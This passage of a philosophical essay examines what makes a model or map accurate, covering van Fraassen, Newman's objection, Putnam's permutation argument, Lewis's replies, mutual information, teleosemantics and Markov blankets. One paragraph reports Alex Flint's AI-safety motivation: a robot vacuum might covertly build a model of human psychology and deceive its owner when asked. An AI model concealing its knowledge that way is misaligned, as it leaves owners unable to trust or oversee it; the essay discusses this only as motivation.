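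Ghins holds that facts make statements true, but he admits that he cannot say what this correspondence consists in and knows of no satisfactory theory of it. His main argument for it is the experience of error, when new evidence forces people to give up a belief and they notice that the facts do not depend on their wishes. The reply to the definition claim may not need Ghins's notion of correspondence, since the engineer needed only a single instance of Tarski's schema and the biologist can do the same.

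Gentile (2017) raises a more practical difficulty in *The Scope of the Construction of Experience in Empiricist Structuralism*. She criticises van Fraassen for counting planetary orbits as observable in much the same way as mountains. She thinks it far from common sense to say that anyone observes an orbit or the growth rate of a deer population. If people could observe orbits, she asks, why did Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers argue for more than a century about the same appearances?

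Her point also limits what Ghins can claim. A spotter can see four deer by a pond, but growth of 20 per cent a year has to be inferred from the counts. That inference depends on the assumption, among others, that the spotters were equally good every spring. If they improved with practice, every count of the deer they saw could be correct and the estimated growth rate still too high. True statements about particular deer connect the curve with the herd, but they do not guarantee that the curve is right.

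Gentile also objects that one phenomenon has many appearances, so van Fraassen cannot identify them, even pragmatically. Taken literally, this objection does not apply to van Fraassen's claim, which is that two questions coincide for one user, not that the herd is a curve. But suppose the biologist also has a curve from an aerial survey that disagrees with D. She has to decide which curve is right, and she can't understand this as a question about how well a theory fits either of them.

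### What connects the curve with the herd

Gentile models her answer on John Locke's view that ideas tell us about outside things because those things cause them. People can build data models in various ways, but the facts limit which ones their measurements can yield. When different procedures at different times give the same result, she thinks scientists may infer that the data model fits the structure of the phenomenon. Jean Perrin's case for atoms is the famous example. Gentile accepts that this inference is permissible but not compelling. *Advantages and tensions of Empiricist Structuralism's perspective* also stresses the object's role in building data models, and finds that van Fraassen's method does not recover a plausible link to phenomena.

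The way a curve was caused can distinguish cases that its use cannot. A biologist might stay at her desk, invent a curve that happens to be the same as D, and sincerely take it to represent the herd. She would be just as incoherent if she doubted that a theory fitting her curve fitted the deer. Yet her curve, like the second guidebook, would have stayed the same if the herd had been half the size, while the counting team's would have changed. Van Fraassen could draw this distinction, since he describes measurement as a physical interaction that people set up to gather information, in a passage that Nguyen quotes, but his answer to the objection doesn't use that description.

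So the definition claim is right about structure-preserving mappings, and the realist can accept this without concluding that science is about graphs. The biologist can assert that the curve describes the herd, just as the engineer asserted the plan, and she has some reason to do so because the herd affects the counts.

### An evaluator with a dataset

An AI system can take the place of the theory, and a dataset the place of the curve. Suppose an evaluator trains a system on the early estimates of the herd and scores its predictions against later ones. The dataset is a data model, and people made choices in producing it, such as dropping the foggy year and multiplying by 12.5. If the multiplier is wrong, the training and test data will both contain the error, so the system will learn it and be scored as correct for repeating it.

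The evaluator is often in a worse position than the biologist, who knows about the fog and has decided to stand by D. The evaluator may have just downloaded the file, and she can compute a score without believing the numbers in it, much as climate scientists can run a scenario they do not expect. The score alone supports only the claim that the system predicts this dataset. To say that it predicts deer, she must also assert that the dataset is accurate, and then anyone can reasonably ask her how the spotters worked.

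A good match with the curve also doesn't determine the birth and death rates separately, which matters more for a world model than for a summary of past growth. The theory fits D as long as b − d is about 0.18. That could mean 0.30 births and 0.12 deaths per deer each year, or 0.50 births and 0.32 deaths. Suppose the council uses contraceptives to halve the birth rate. In the first case the herd keeps growing, at about 3 per cent a year, and in the second it shrinks by about 7 per cent. An agent that had learned the wrong pair would score perfectly on the dataset but give the council bad advice.

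Van Fraassen's account of how models come to represent carries over poorly to trained networks. The N in the biologist's equation stands for the number of deer because she says it does, but nobody has said what a number inside a trained network stands for. If things represent only when someone uses them to, then either the evaluator makes the network's state represent the herd by choosing a mapping, or the network itself counts as a user. Van Fraassen's 2008 book doesn't help with the second option because, as Ghins notes, he refuses there to deal with mental representation "in any sense". When the system prints "there will be 1,493 deer next spring", the evaluator can read the sentence as English and judge it as she would a biologist's forecast. The system's internal state needs some other connection with the deer, and the obvious candidate is a causal one.

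## Proofs that shared structure alone fits almost any world

If nobody has said what a network's internal states stand for, an evaluator could try to find out by pairing them directly with things in the world, without a reference model. She would call the network accurate if some pairing preserves the structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that a test like this is almost impossible to fail.

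Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, criticizes Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, class Russell's theory of perception with Locke's, on which perceptions represent their external causes. Russell thought people could infer the structure of these causes but not what they are like in themselves. Someone who hears a rising scale can infer that the stimuli form a series in some respect, without knowing which. Newman compares this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

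### Four rooms and four objects

Newman counts two systems as having the same structure if they are isomorphic, so all that matters is which members are related to which. His example is a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The lines don't have to resemble acquaintance for the map to have the same structure as the group.

Suppose the robot's map shows a kitchen, a hall, an office and a store in a ring, with a door between each room and the next and another between the store and the kitchen. Pair the rooms, in that order, with four unrelated objects: a teaspoon, a pine cone, a hat and the Moon. Then call two objects "ring-linked" if and only if the map shows a door between the rooms paired with them. The teaspoon is ring-linked to the pine cone, the pine cone to the hat, the hat to the Moon, and the Moon to the teaspoon. This definition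 guarantees that the objects have the same structure as the map.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the rooms with the objects, and the recipe works for all of them. (They give only three different rings, since rotating or reflecting a ring leaves everything with the same neighbours.) It also works for any other structure. If R is a relation on a set A, and h pairs A one to one with a set B, define a relation S on B by

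S(h(x), h(y)) if and only if R(x, y).

Then h preserves the structure, whatever B contains. So anyone who says "some relation among these objects forms a ring of four" has told us only that there are four objects.

The claim becomes informative once someone specifies the relation. Four rooms make six pairs, and each pair may or may not share a door, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible layouts.

| Claim about the four rooms | Layouts it excludes, out of 64 |
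|---|---|
| Some relation among the rooms forms a ring | 0 |
| The relation "shares a door with" forms a ring | 61 |
| Exactly the pairs that share a door on the map share one in the building | 63 |

*Is Structure Not Enough* explains why the first row is so awkward for Russell. People should have to discover facts about the external world by experience, but Newman's theorem implies that all they could discover is how many things there are. Whether the first row applies to Russell depends on what he meant. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings. On the first, structural knowledge amounts to a claim about number. On the second, it is knowledge of how the relations are arranged, but not of which object is which. The second reading resembles the middle row, which is far from trivial.

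### Restricting the relations that count

Excluding relations that are only lists of pairs, such as "ring-linked", doesn't help much. Newman considers the obvious objection that such relations are a cheat, and calls them "fictitious", meaning that their only property is to hold between the things they hold between. But the teaspoon and the hat are manufactured, while the pine cone and the Moon are not, so the real relation "exactly one of the two is manufactured" holds between just the ring-linked pairs. Newman's own example uses four events that someone has named a, α, β and γ. The real relation of having names from different alphabets holds between a and each of the others, and between no other pair.

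A defender of Russell can then say that only *important* relations count. Newman replies that we couldn't apply this rule to unperceived things if we knew only which things the relations hold between. Importance would have to be a basic quality of the world, which he thinks absurd.

Some later structuralists instead hold the observable part of a theory fixed. They keep the usual meanings of the observational words and replace each theoretical term with "there is some relation such that", which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) objects that this position is barely distinguishable from van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. If a theory is right about everything observable, its Ramsey sentence adds little about the rest of the world beyond the number of things in it, which would not tell an engineer whether there is a cavity behind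 a wall.

Newman himself amends the view by admitting that people know at least one relation directly. He suggests "causal proximity", roughly the relation between events that overlap or are near each other in space and time. Structural claims about that relation can be false, so they are no longer trivial. But people first encounter proximity among their own perceptions and have to extend the notion to atoms that nobody perceives. Newman also admits that if people can know one nonstructural fact about the outside world, an idealist may ask why they can't know others.

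### Bare worlds and described worlds

If an evaluator drops the reference model and treats the world as a collection of bare objects, any model with the right number of states will match it, so a match is uninformative. A match is informative if she treats the world as containing rooms that share doors, but then she seems to be using a description as the reference again. Van Fraassen made a similar point about dividing a herd into individual animals or families.

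The second option is less damaging than it looks. As with the deer, choosing what to ask about doesn't determine the answer. Which of the 64 layouts is correct depends on where the builders put the doors.

A critic can accept all this and still ask what makes the words "shares a door with" refer to sharing a door rather than to being ring-linked. Hilary Putnam developed this question into a general argument against realism between 1977 and 1981.

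### Cats, cherries and ideal theories

One of Putnam's arguments applies Newman's recipe to a whole language.

1. Suppose every name in the language refers to an object, and every predicate applies to certain objects, just as realists think.
2. Choose any permutation π of the objects in the world, which is a rule that swaps them around without leaving any out.
3. Reinterpret all the words at once. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to the pair ⟨x, y⟩ now applies to ⟨π(x), π(y)⟩.
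4. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence that was true is still true and every sentence that was false is still false.
5. Therefore no collection of true sentences, however large, settles what their words refer to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes a version in which "cat" refers to cats\* and "mat" refers to mats\*. In the actual world, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees. Putnam defines "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. Comparing their truth values in other circumstances therefore does not distinguish the two sentences.

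Permutation changes what sentences are about without changing which ones are true. Another argument is meant to show that a good enough theory cannot be false. Putnam first gave it in *Realism and Reason* and set it out in detail in *Models and Reality* (1980). In logic, a model of a theory is a set of objects with an interpretation of the theory's words that makes all its sentences true. This differs from a world model, which is something inside an agent.

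1. Let T be an ideal theory, one that scientists would be rational to accept as evidence keeps accumulating and that never leads to a false prediction about anything observable.
2. T is consistent, so by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model.
3. The objects in that model may be numbers. But if the world is infinite and T implies that it is, the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem supplies a model the same size as the world, and one can replace its objects one for one with things in the world.
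4. One can do this in such a way that the words for observable things still apply to the right ones.
5. On the resulting interpretation T is true, and the interpretation meets every observational and theoretical test.
6. If nothing else could make an interpretation the intended one, T is simply true, and the realist's idea that it might be false makes no sense.

Suppose T implies that there is a cavity behind a wall that nobody ever opens, but the wall is solid. A realist will say T is wrong because anyone who drilled would hit brick. Putnam answers that statements about what *would* happen also need interpreting, and that the same method supplies an interpretation on which they agree with T.

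Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that the argument hardly depends on the famous theorems. A consistent theory has a model by definition, and one can copy that model onto any large enough collection of things. He credits Newman with anticipating the argument, and he finds its conclusion incredible because it means that an ideal theory can be wrong only about the size of the world.

### "Just more theory"

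Most realists will want to say that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". If we add the causal theory to T, the permutation reinterprets the word "causes" along with all the others. "Causes" then stands for a different relation, causes\*, and the added sentences are true. He thinks the word could stand for one particular relation only if "metaphysical glue" already attached it to that relation.

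Putnam also applies this to minds. Some psychologists thought of the brain as a computer that works in an internal language. Putnam asks how the symbols of that language come to stand for anything outside the computer if the program for using them refers only to what is inside it. The same question arises for a trained network, and a theorem analogous to Newman's applies if an evaluator may choose any mapping from the network's states.

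Putnam blamed the problem on the assumption that people could know completely how to use a language and still need an interpretation for it. He did not conclude that "cat" might mean cherries. In his view, understanding a language means mastering ways of verifying its sentences, so it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. This brings him close to the truth claim.

Lewis doubts that the argument supports so strong a conclusion. Even if it worked, there would still be a world with parts that nobody made up, and a theory would still be true or false on each interpretation, but too many interpretations would count as intended. That is a problem about how words refer to things, and it doesn't follow that accuracy is agreement among models.

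### What model theory is for

In *The model-theoretic argument*, Sher thinks Putnam uses the wrong tool. Alfred Tarski developed models to identify which sentences follow logically from others. "Some cats are asleep" follows from "Some cats are black and asleep" whatever "cat" means, so logicians let "cat" refer to anything while holding "some" and "and" fixed. Models in which "cat" refers to trees exist because of this design, and we learn nothing new about the word "cat" from them.

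This is a good reason not to expect model theory to supply a theory of reference. But the permutation argument needs very little model theory, and Sher gives it a separate answer. Some notions stay the same under every permutation, including identity, "there is at least one" and the number of things with a given property. This is why number is what remains in Newman's theorem. Sher agrees that neither a pattern of truth values nor a set of uninterpreted sentences can fix what other words refer to. But a theory of reference is not uninterpreted, because theorists take a word such as "cause" from other theories that have already partly settled what it applies to. They can also revise it later as they learn more.

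Sher has to assume that some words already have meanings while people examine others, as in Neurath's image of a ship repaired at sea. This assumption seems reasonable for engineers, who begin with a language. It is less helpful for a network whose states start without an interpretation, and it doesn't explain how words first came to refer to things.

### Stating a constraint and meeting it

Lewis's main reply is that Putnam confuses two requirements. If C is a causal constraint on reference, an interpretation has to conform to C, which is much harder than making the sentences of a theory *about* C come out true.

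Under one rule, a cell in the robot's map stands for whatever surface reflected the laser pulses that filled it. An interpretation that pairs the cell with the Moon breaks this rule, because the pulses bounced off a wall. Someone can reinterpret the sentence that states the rule so that it is true of the Moon, but the pulses still bounced off the wall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example from mathematics that seems to support Lewis. In standard set theory one can prove that there are uncountably many real numbers, meaning that they cannot be paired one to one with the whole numbers. But by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, if the axioms are consistent, they have a model that contains only countably many objects. The sentence "there are uncountably many real numbers" is true in that model, even though the condition it states seems not to be met. Putnam used the same example to argue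 for the opposite conclusion, that axioms and observations do not fix what "uncountable" means, so the example is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

Lewis explains why the dispute gets stuck. A challenger asks how words can refer to definite things. The realist describes a constraint, and the challenger asks how the words of that description refer. The realist can never win under these rules, but his description may still be correct. Putnam's side calls this dogmatism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry says that realists can't settle for a stand-off because Putnam claims to have shown that their view is incoherent. Realists do owe an account of the constraint. But they can resist the charge of incoherence as long as a constraint could hold without anyone stating it, and Putnam's construction doesn't rule that out.

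Putnam's own position also seems to need this possibility. If "verification" is just another word that needs interpreting, then mastering ways of verifying sentences won't fix reference either. Putnam can reply that the actual use of the language matters, not a theory of its use. That is fair, but a realist can also say that causes themselves matter, not a theory of them, especially since people's use of "wall" includes touching walls and walking into them.

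The causal reply assumes that things stand in definite causal relations whether or not anyone has a word for them. Its defenders must also specify which causes are relevant. Putnam notes that the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks, and the robot's readings depend on its battery as well as on the walls. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception, so appealing to causes is not enough by itself.

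### Natural properties

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. On this view, the members of some classes share real similarities, while most classes are arbitrary. Silver things belong together more than metal things do, and metal things more than green things. "Grue" things, which are green if someone has examined them before a certain date and blue otherwise, belong together even less. The more natural a class is, the more eligible it is for a word to refer to. The correct interpretation best balances choosing natural referents with making the speaker's whole theory true. Cherries may be as natural as cats, but causes\* is a far more contrived relation than causing.

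With this constraint, an ideal theory can again be false, because every interpretation that makes it true might use properties too contrived for anyone to mean. The constraint also gives Russell's defenders a version of the distinction Newman thought absurd, between important and trivial relations. The relation "exactly one of the two is manufactured" is real, but it would count as less natural than, say, being less than a metre apart.

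This requires assuming that the world itself has such similarities, whatever classifications people use. Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover such properties, for instance mass and charge, and that everyday kinds such as cats are less natural because defining them in terms of those properties takes a long chain of definitions. His reply is more convincing for electrons than for doors. A physicist would need a very long definition for "shares a door with" and probably also for "exactly one of the two is manufactured", and it isn't obvious how anyone would compare their lengths.

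Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, but this matters little if the possible referents are close together. A line on the robot's map might stand for the surface of the plaster or for the brick 2 cm behind it. An engineer who reports an error of 5 cm should say which she means, but the map describes the wall under either interpretation, not something unrelated like the Moon.

Naturalness helps less in choosing between equally natural targets. The map's ring of four fits the seasons as well as it fits the rooms, since the seasons also form a cycle. If the map also records widths in metres and a charging point in the store, it fits the rooms much better. But suppose the third and fourth floors of the building have the same plan, down to the charging point. The map fits both equally well, and the rooms on one floor are no more natural than those on the other. If a builder now moves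 a partition on the fourth floor, the map is still accurate if it is a map of the third. Presumably it is, because the robot took its readings there.

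## Defining the match as a physical relation

The robot's map is a map of the third floor because the robot took its readings there. Perhaps a criterion could define the match itself through physical links of this kind. Such a criterion would directly refute the definition claim, because it would relate two parts of the world, such as a wall and a region of computer memory, without a theorist choosing a mapping between them.

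### From the shoelace to the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, raises the objection himself in *The Useful Idea of Truth*. He grants that anyone who judges a belief to be true is comparing ideas in her own head. He replies that although beliefs determine people's predictions, only reality determines what happens to them. A man who believes he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall.

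Yudkowsky then traces how reality affects a belief. Sunlight bounces off an untied shoelace and enters the eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule in the retina. This triggers nerve impulses, which the visual cortex turns into a picture. The brain can compare this new signal with its earlier belief that the laces were tied. This comparison is Carnap's first operation with the physiology added. Both things compared are brain states, but the shoelace helped to produce one of them.

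For Yudkowsky, a belief is true if reality meets its truth condition, and causes explain how beliefs come to be true. One of his examples shows why he shouldn't define truth itself as a causal chain. If someone sends a photon so far into space that the expansion of the universe stops any trace of it from ever coming back, he thinks it is true that the photon continues to exist, although this will never affect anyone's experience. The causal chain from the shoelace to the brain also doesn't explain which parts of language go with which parts of the world, and a reader commenting on *The Useful Idea of Truth* replied that many correspondence theorists also want a theory of reference to explain this.

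### Counting the bits

John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, wants a mathematical theory of the processes that make maps. In *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, he argues that people should judge a belief's accuracy by what caused it, and that information theory already provides a way to measure how well a map corresponds to its territory. The LessWrong Wiki's *Beliefs require observations* similarly equates knowledge with the correlation between belief and reality, "which is mutual information".

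The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain it is, in bits. One fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which their separate entropies exceed their joint entropy, a relation that an essay in the collection Read the Sequences also gives:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose an office door is open on a random half of mornings. A robot stores a bit, 1 for open and 0 for shut, which is correct on 90 per cent of mornings. A second robot's bit is wrong on 90 per cent of mornings, and a third robot stores the result of a coin toss.

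| Robot | Open, stores 1 | Open, stores 0 | Shut, stores 1 | Shut, stores 0 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.53 bits |
| Wrong 90% of the time | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 bits |

For the first robot, the door and the stored bit each have an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is −2(0.45 log₂ 0.45) − 2(0.05 log₂ 0.05), or about 1.47 bits, which leaves 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits of mutual information. The second robot has the same four probabilities in a different order, so its mutual information is the same.

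That makes sense as a measure of what an outsider could learn. Anyone who knows the second robot's habit can reverse its bit and be right about the door on 90 per cent of mornings. But if the robot itself treats 1 as "open", it will keep driving into a shut door. Mutual information measures how strongly the map and the door are connected, so a reliably wrong map scores as high as a reliably right one. The measure is also symmetric, so the door carries 0.53 bits about the robot's memory, though nobody would call the door a model of the robot.

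Wentworth points to another gap by asking how a theory could still count a street map as accurate when the company that makes it from photographs throws away most of the information in them. The definition of mutual information allows physical variables, since X can be the position of a door and Y the charge in a memory cell, so one reader was wrong to object that it holds only between representations. The objection does apply to estimating mutual information in practice, because engineers need records of the door, but this repeats the claim about checking.

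### Flint's four definitions

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint asks what knowledge is "at the level of physics". He describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of it. Flint wants to define what would make this claim true without presupposing any agents or computers. His motivation is AI safety. If a robot vacuum cleaner is building a model of human psychology, its owner will want to know before it acts on the model, and asking the machine won't help if it is deceptive. Flint tries four definitions and rejects them all.

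He begins with resemblance. As sailors chart a coast, the marks on their paper look more and more like the coastline. But if they save the chart as a computer file, the memory chip doesn't look like a coast, and a single snapshot of the chip may not reveal that it holds a chart.

Mutual information can detect a map in any format. If an object is put in a different place in the container on each run and a computer finds it with a camera, the computer's memory will vary with the object's position, however the computer stores that position. But the computer's casing will vary too, because light from the object also strikes the casing and disturbs its atoms. If knowledge is defined as mutual information, even a rock orbiting the Earth accumulates an enormous amount of knowledge about human affairs.

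One reader, duck_master, accepted this conclusion, at least for the rock considered as a quantum object. Another asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. Flint replied that he wants to know what an AI is in a position to act on. Videos of people would worry him less than a worked-out psychology, even if the videos contained all the data needed to produce one. The rock may also contain less information than he supposes, because heat and stray light disturb its atoms too. These disturbances will hide the traces of most human affairs from anyone who doesn't know exactly what their effects were.

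*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the next relevant post, tries to exclude such traces. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In computer memory, for instance, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low", and an engineer can predict the computer's next step from the highs and lows alone. On this definition, knowledge is mutual information between the high-level states in a region and the low-level states of the whole system. The faint marks on the rock don't count because they belong to no such layer.

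Flint's counterexample is a computer that stores every image from its camera and does nothing else with them. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that turns the images into a model. This follows from the data processing inequality: if a machine computes a model Z from recordings Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where X is the surroundings. Building a model from recordings seems to turn data into knowledge, yet it never adds information about the world, and it can lose some if the machine then deletes the recordings.

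A commenter pointed out a further problem, which Flint conceded. The low-level state of the whole system includes that of the region, which determines the region's high-level state. The mutual information is therefore just the entropy of the high-level state. By this measure, a 1,000-bit memory that fills with random noise would gain 1,000 bits of "knowledge". Comparing the region only with its surroundings would prevent this, but it would not solve the problem with the camera.

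The camera example suggests that a definition should consider how easily someone can use the information. One proposal, from duck_master, is that knowledge is actionable if its representation is simple enough. Flint answered that notches in wood could record the Moon's path very simply but would still be less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics in a complicated file format. Another option is to count only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. Processing could then increase the amount of information counted, but someone would have to specify the reader.

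### Swapping the bend

The last definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), identifies knowledge by its effects. Imagine that a go-kart's computer detects a right turn ahead and plans for it, but the world is then frozen and the right turn is replaced with a left turn. The worse the kart drives compared with how it would have driven if it had approached the left turn all along, the more it had learned about the right turn. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall does equally well in both cases, even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor data. This definition therefore avoids the problem with the camera.

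The test also distinguishes the two robots that have 0.53 bits each. Suppose each robot goes through the door if its stored bit is 1 and takes a detour if it is 0. The first robot normally chooses the right route on 90 per cent of mornings, but this falls to 10 per cent if someone changes the state of the door after the robot has stored its bit. For the second robot, the same change raises the figure from 10 to 90 per cent. But the test can tell the robots apart only because it uses a standard of performance, which somebody has to supply.

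Flint's counterexample is a ship that charts a coast and sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so the definition implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, although a visitor would have seen an accurate map taking shape. Charlie Steiner replied that people call the chart knowledge because they expect charts to be legible to someone. Working this out from the positions of atoms would require modeling the people who might read the chart.

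Wentworth suggested treating a lack of information as a constraint on choice. If a medieval smith can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them the same way, and a note that marks them differently removes the constraint. This covers a chart that somebody could have used but didn't. But both replies assume an agent who can read the chart, and Flint had hoped to define knowledge without assuming an agent.

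### Causes are never wrong

*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* makes the more general objection that a causal relation simply holds and can't be good or bad in the way a representation can. Ptolemy's beliefs about the Sun's motion were causally connected with the Sun but still false. A correspondence theorist must therefore distinguish the right sort of causal connection from the wrong sort, which the essay argues would again require unmediated access to the world.

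The robots support the point about causes, since the door affects both robots' memories equally reliably, even though one robot is usually wrong. The point about access is weaker, because a connection may be of the right sort even if nobody can tell that it is. Still, a realist ought to define the right sort without using the word "accurate".

Many philosophers have looked for the answer in functions. A heart can pump badly because pumping is its function, whereas a stone can't roll downhill badly. Teleosemantics is the view that representations also get their correctness conditions from functions. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down towards the low-oxygen water they need to survive. If the bacteria are moved to the southern hemisphere,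 the same magnets guide them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets respond to the field as reliably as before, but something has gone wrong.

The magnets still line up with the magnetic field, so it isn't obvious that they are wrong. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal, which she calls the consumer. Swimming where the magnets point helped these bacteria's ancestors survive because it took them to water with little oxygen. On her account, the signal therefore represents where that water is, so in the south it is false. By the same reasoning, if training had taught the second robot's wheels to go through the door on a 0, then 0 would mean "open", and its map would be right 90 per cent of the time.

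Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, which matters for trained networks. On his view, a representation's content depends on a correlation or structural correspondence that helps explain how the system carries out its tasks. Mutual information and resemblance are therefore useful, but neither is enough by itself. Miłkowski similarly argues in *Correspondence Is Information* that one object can stand in a huge number of correspondences, and he regards this as an advantage. A correspondence is trivial until people ground the classifications it relates. After that, it carries information even without a user, but it serves as a representation only when something uses it.

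Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, applies the idea to maps in an essay on teleosemantics. Roughly, something is a map of a territory if a process has optimised it to correspond to that territory. This definition handles Flint's examples well. The sunken chart is a map because sailors made it to show the coast, just as an eye is for seeing even if the animal dies before opening it. The rock has no such function, and the camera's function is to store images rather than to predict anything.

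But a function depends on history, which a snapshot of a physical system doesn't show. Suppose loose parts came together by chance into an exact duplicate of a trained vacuum cleaner. If only training or design can supply a function, the duplicate has no model of its owners, even though it will behave exactly like the original. An owner worried about what the original can do should worry just as much about the duplicate. Function is a better answer to the 2015 essay's question about correctness than to Flint's question about power.

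### Whether functions are in nature

For Millikan, functions are part of nature. Animals have hearts today partly because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and this would be true even if nobody had ever described a heart. John Searle accepted that hearts pump blood and that this keeps animals alive, but he thought that calling pumping their function adds a value, such as the value of survival, that comes from observers.

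Searle is right that natural selection doesn't make survival good. Millikan can answer that she needs only a difference between what a mechanism did when selection favoured it and what it is doing now. That difference provides only a minimal norm, but it is enough to make the bacterium's signal false in the south.

The exact function is harder to specify. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and where they evolved, most of these were food. Philosophers still dispute whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small dark moving thing", because selection would have favoured the same frogs either way.

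A version of this problem arises for trained systems, with practical consequences. The system in the deer example was trained to match a file of estimates of the herd's size, calculated with the wrong multiplier. If its function is whatever training selected for, that function is to predict the numbers in the file, and the system succeeds when it repeats the error. But if its makers' intentions determine its function, it is supposed to predict the number of deer, and repeating the error is a failure. A functional theorist can choose the second answer, since people do give functions to the things they make, but then the function is ascribed by people.

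### The Markov blanket dispute

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about where an organism ends. Karl Friston's free energy principle describes living things as keeping down a quantity that limits how surprising their sensory states are. To apply it, a theorist has to separate an organism's internal states from the states outside, and Friston uses a Markov blanket to do so. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on statistical networks. A set of variables B is a blanket between internal states I and external states E if

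P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B).

Once someone knows B, learning about E gives her no further information about I. For example, if the wall affects the robot's map only through the laser readings, the readings form a blanket between the wall and the map.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston and others treat a statistical tool as a physical boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help scientists make inferences with a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to mark the real edge of an organism. They argue that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify moving from the first to the second without further philosophical premises.

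Suppose a robot uses light pulses to map a wall. The wall affects the returning pulse, the pulse affects the sensor, and the sensor affects the map, with no other routes between them. The map is then conditionally independent of the wall given the sensor's state, but also given the state of the light pulse, which is outside the robot. Since the conditional independence equation holds for both, it can't be used to locate the robot's surface.

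Ramstead and colleagues reply that the critics have misunderstood what the principle is for. They argue that it is openly a scientist's model, describing systems that behave as if they were modelling their surroundings, and that mapping something that behaves like a map doesn't confuse the map with the territory. This is a good defence of people who use the principle that way, but it doesn't help those who want to use a blanket to determine where a mind or an organism ends, and they were the critics' main target.

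*The map, the territory, and the cartographer* (2022), one of more than thirty commentaries on the original article, argues that the purely formal option, which treats blankets only as tools, sidelines the question of how an agent's model relates to the real world by leaving it to the empirical sciences. That is a fair complaint about a theory of representation, but the empirical sciences seem a reasonable place to look for the edge of a robot.

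### Variables that someone chose

Someone chose the variables in all these definitions, such as "open" and "shut" for the door or "high" and "low" for a memory cell, but the names of the states do not affect the match. Mutual information is the same whether the robot stores 0 for open and 1 for shut or the reverse, just as a corridor stays the same length when measured in feet. A finer variable, such as the door's angle, can change the mutual information, but it also changes the question. These points answer a critic who concludes from the choice of variables that the match holds only relative to a model. If the critic adds that words such as "door" and "causes" also need interpreting, that is Putnam's "just more theory" argument again, and Lewis's reply still applies.

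A formal correspondence criterion can relate two physical things. One might say, for example, that a memory cell correctly represents a door if the door is open and the cell is in the state that training linked to an open door. The claim that such criteria by definition only compare one model with another is therefore too strong, although this example works only if training fixes what the cell's states are about.

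The probabilities are harder to defend than the variables. Mutual information depends on a probability distribution, and a single door on a single morning doesn't have one. Suppose a caretaker opens the door according to a timetable that looks random to everyone else. The first robot's memory carries 0.53 bits about the door for an engineer who has never seen the timetable, but none for the caretaker, who already knows whether the door is open. If the probabilities express what someone knows, the amount of information depends on that person's knowledge, while the door's position does not.

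Flint tries to avoid this by imagining many runs of the same system, but someone still has to decide what varies between runs and how often. Counting actual mornings would make the frequencies a matter of fact, but a short series of coincidences could then look like a connection. The engineer and the caretaker can, however, agree on whether the robot would have stored a different bit if the door had been shut. They can test this by shutting the door before the robot's next reading and checking its memory, whatever either of them knew beforehand.

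## Criteria that match cause and effect

Shutting a door and then reading a robot's memory is an intervention on a physical system. Formal criteria can also use interventions. A causal criterion still compares two models, but it tests whether they predict the same effects when something is changed, as well as whether they have the same structure. Newman's trick of declaring unrelated objects to be "ring-linked" does not obviously work against such a test, because picking up the teaspoon does nothing to the pine cone.

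### Two routes to one prediction

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, wanted to know when two structural causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, and a physicist can model the motion of every one or just the temperature and pressure. Their criterion uses two functions. The state mapping, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The intervention mapping, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that the detailed model allows,

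τ(outcome of i in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(i) in the simple model.

Where chance plays a part, an outcome is a probability distribution over states.

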